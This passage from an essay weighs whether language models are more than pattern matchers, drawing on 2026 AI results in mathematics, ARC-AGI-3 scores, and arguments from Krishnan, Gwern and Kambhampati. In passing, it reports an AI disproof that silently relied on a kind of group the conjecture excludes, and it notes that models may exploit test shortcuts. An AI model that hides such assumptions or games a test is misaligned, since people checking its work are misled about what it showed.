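
Most of these parts were already known. Mathematicians had long used such towers to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had made a similar argument, in which products of prime factors are sorted into classes and some classes must contain several products. The new part was to keep the primes fixed and let the number fields grow, in a problem about the flat plane. Many-dimensional number systems are a natural choice for codes and sphere packings because those involve many dimensions from the start, but there is no such obvious reason to use them for a problem in the plane.

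Sawin explains why people were unlikely to stumble on this step. The obvious generalisation is to replace the Gaussian integers with one other number field and enlarge the grid as Erdős did. That gives Erdős's bound again, so the result gives no reason to think the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the fields grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

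The nine differ on how original the proof is. Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one, though nobody had a particular reason to. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. One hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is valuable because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Another would be to try number fields of increasing size with primes of limited size. He guesses the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the one for the celebrated proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related problem of Erdős's.

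In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), many agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access independently arrived at the central architecture of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration. The researchers chose a problem they knew had an answer, but the result suggests that models can reach this idea from older mathematics.

The disproof therefore looks like an ingenious recombination of known techniques. A sceptic could call that interpolation, since the model had presumably read about each of them, but much of human mathematics is interpolation by that standard. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recalls the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly. He was stunned to find his own favourite trick in two of OpenAI's later solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart".

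### Counterexamples, algorithms and proofs

Gowers first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn it had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof would have seemed to require a major new idea. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) describes the same asymmetry, that one counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture while a proof has to cover every case.

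In July, a second famous conjecture fell to a counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. It holds that a map of this kind that can be reversed near every point can be reversed as a whole, so that no two inputs give the same output. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map that disproves this, and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map turns x, y and z into:

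- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches small volumes, is −2 everywhere. It is never 0, so the map is reversible near every point. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0).

Anyone can check this in a few minutes, but finding the map was much harder. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, gives a formula showing that the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant terms. All of them have to cancel, so a brute-force search is very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians have since found a structure behind the map. A cubic polynomial with roots 1, 2 and 3 can be factored into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which root the linear factor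 has. So three different pairs of polynomials can have the same product, even though multiplication is reversible near each pair. Tao turns this multiplication into the counterexample, although he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is harder to attribute to luck with a single case. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on up to three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case must grow exponentially with n. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input. An algorithm refutes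 the hypothesis only if it is fast enough on every possible list of conditions, so the proof has to cover all of them.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of these, or 21%, are counterexamples. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so OpenAI cannot have used the very large teams of agents it had used before. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Models therefore no longer specialise in counterexamples, whatever advantage they had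 in finding them in May.

"Recombination" may not describe all of these results either. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years. She said that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes researchers normally use. She was reading it on the first night, when hardly anyone had understood it, so closer study may find familiar parts in it.

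The results also have limits. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that three proofs were withdrawn within days and 14 others needed repairs. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* mentions that a supposed disproof of another conjecture reportedly failed because the AI system used a kind of group the conjecture excludes, without stating this.

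Mathematics is also only one field, so success there doesn't establish breadth. But it requires people to draw correct conclusions from premises nobody has combined before, which is much of what critics said pattern matching could not do. A critic who replies that such systems must be doing more than matching patterns can still hold that pattern matching is limited, but no longer that these systems are only pattern matchers.

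### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how well a system learns something new. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 uses game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover by playing.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

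The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores comes from the setup around the model. So its failures on the standard setup don't show that it couldn't learn those games, and its perfect score is due partly to the setup.

Results on a similar test have weakened the sceptics' case before. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* originally cited puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, which the models of early 2024 did badly on. When researchers disguised the puzzles with unfamiliar words, even the largest models solved almost none. The author later added that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions, and that this should significantly raise people's confidence that language models can reason in general.

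These results are evidence that a language model can pick up a new skill from a short experience. They are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, which also counts the practice a system had beforehand. A person comes to an ARC game with a lifetime of experience, but a model has read trillions of words and may have practised on many similar games. Models may also exploit regularities that the designers didn't intend. Quanta Magazine describes work by Mitchell in which reasoning models did well on analogy-like visual puzzles with the help of "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

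### Patterns and what generates them

Rohit Krishnan makes a more fundamental objection in *Epicycles All The Way Down*. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding smaller circles, called epicycles, to circular orbits, without discovering the law of gravity. He argues that language models similarly fit the patterns in their data without finding the process that generated them. That would explain why they do so well on most questions and then make absurd mistakes on unusual ones.

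Part of Krishnan's case is mathematical. Many different programs can produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't reveal which program produced it. He cites E. M. Gold's proof that, roughly, no method can be sure of eventually identifying the right rule from positive examples alone if the range of possible rules is wide enough. Suppose someone lists the members of a set one by one, starting with 2, 4, 6, 8. The set might be all the even numbers, or only those up to some enormous number. A learner who always assumes that the set ends at the largest number so far will never settle on the infinite set, but one who at some point decides that it is infinite will be wrong about some finite set that starts the same way.

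The theorem applies to any learner, including people, so it can't show a special weakness of pattern matching. It also matters less for a system that gets negative examples. Krishnan accepts that reasoning models get such examples when they try ideas that turn out to fail.

Krishnan trained small transformers on cellular automata and on combinations of simple waves, and found that they had trouble learning the underlying rules. He also cites *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, in which models learned to predict planetary orbits by approximating the paths, without learning the law behind them. In a footnote, he reports that other language models, when he asked them for criticism, objected that the orbit result shows only that a network didn't learn the law from ordinary next-token training, not that it couldn't represent the law.

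That objection seems right, and it applies to his cellular automata too. A transformer can store a table of eight patterns, so if it fails to learn such a table, the problem is in the training. Other training has produced an exact method, as in the small transformers that learned modular addition.

Krishnan's conclusion is milder than his title. He accepts that models sometimes discover the real rule when their data cover enough aspects of it, and that for most purposes what they do counts as reasoning. He expects machines that can do every job people do now but aren't yet adaptable enough to do every job people might invent.

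### Why models need so much data

Good evidence supports that doubt. Researchers who try to train models on about as much language as a child gets use about 100 million words, roughly 1/100,000 of an ordinary pretraining dataset. Krishnan makes a similar comparison with driving. People learn with about 50 hours of instruction, whereas by 2019 the self-driving company Waymo had covered 20 million miles on real roads and 10 billion in simulation.

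In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen finds all the usual explanations inadequate. One is that children see and hear far more than words. But most of that input is repetitive, and people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence. Another is that children choose what to learn. But they often choose badly, for instance by watching the same video hundreds of times. A third is that learning requires a body. But training on robotics data has so far done little to improve performance on other tasks, while robots have benefited from models trained on text.

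Language models need enormous amounts of data for their initial training, but not for each new skill afterwards. For example, they can learn to translate an unfamiliar language from a single book in their prompt. Gwern also notes that neural networks seem about as good as people or animals at learning from small amounts of data when both get the same task.

Gwern suspects the trouble lies in how models and brains trade memory against abstraction. A large model can memorise whole pages after seeing them once. People forget most of what they read, and nearly all of their early childhood, but they generalise more robustly and are much harder to fool with tiny changes to an image. On this account, training leads a model to the nearest solution that fits its data, which is a mixture of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts. These are useful, and many work on new examples, but they keep the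 model from finding a simpler method that would work far more widely.

The best evidence that a network can move beyond memorising comes from grokking, a phenomenon in small networks. A network trained on a simple arithmetic problem first memorises its examples and gets nearly every new one wrong. If training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the examples, it sometimes switches to a method that also solves the new ones. The network's design and the data stay the same throughout, so memorising was not the limit of what such a network could learn.

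Gwern proposes deliberately inducing grokking in language models. The models would have at least 10 trillion weights, far more than today's, and would train on a small, varied collection of text, in large steps that keep pushing them away from memorised solutions. He presents this as speculation, and it would be expensive to test. Nobody knows whether grokking would happen at that scale.

The data gap shows that current models fall well short of people if efficiency is the measure, but it doesn't show that pattern matching is the reason. Gwern's remedy would still be a neural network that learns patterns from text, and people may learn that way too. The most likely cause is how models are currently trained, although no one has yet shown that a different training method closes the gap.

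### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine raises a different worry, that models may reach correct answers through a process that has little to do with reasoning. Part of the evidence is the finding that wrong reasoning traces can work as well as correct ones. In another study, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had almost no effect on their answers to math questions.

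Kambhampati compares a reasoning trace to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words matter only if they bring back something useful. This would explain why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where developers can reward any trace that leads to a correct result, even if the model has not learned a general method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the unit distance proof came from the model's own reasoning, with no proof checker to guide it. He also says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer fail in the ways that critics reported in 2025.

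Even if Kambhampati is right about the mechanism, a proof is valid however its author came to it, and retrieval that can settle open problems is powerful enough to make the second premise doubtful. His account would then explain how a pattern matcher succeeds, not show that it can't. Mitchell's practical concern still applies. To trust a system where they can't check its results, people need to know that it reaches its answers for the right reasons.

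Judging research proposals is a task of that kind. Baig, Joren and Benton tested it in *TASTE* (2026) by asking models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

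With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so even the best result is weak evidence of any judgement. The experts' labels are also an imperfect standard, since people match them only about three-quarters of the time. Still, Astra scored below chance in the same month that it got 100% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently do well at one demanding task without having research judgement, which is evidence against breadth in present models.

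Training is again a likely explanation. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good, so developers have little feedback for training models. Experts presumably acquire their judgement by learning patterns too, as they see which projects work out. If models stayed near chance after training on the outcomes of thousands of past projects, the case for a deeper limit would be much stronger.
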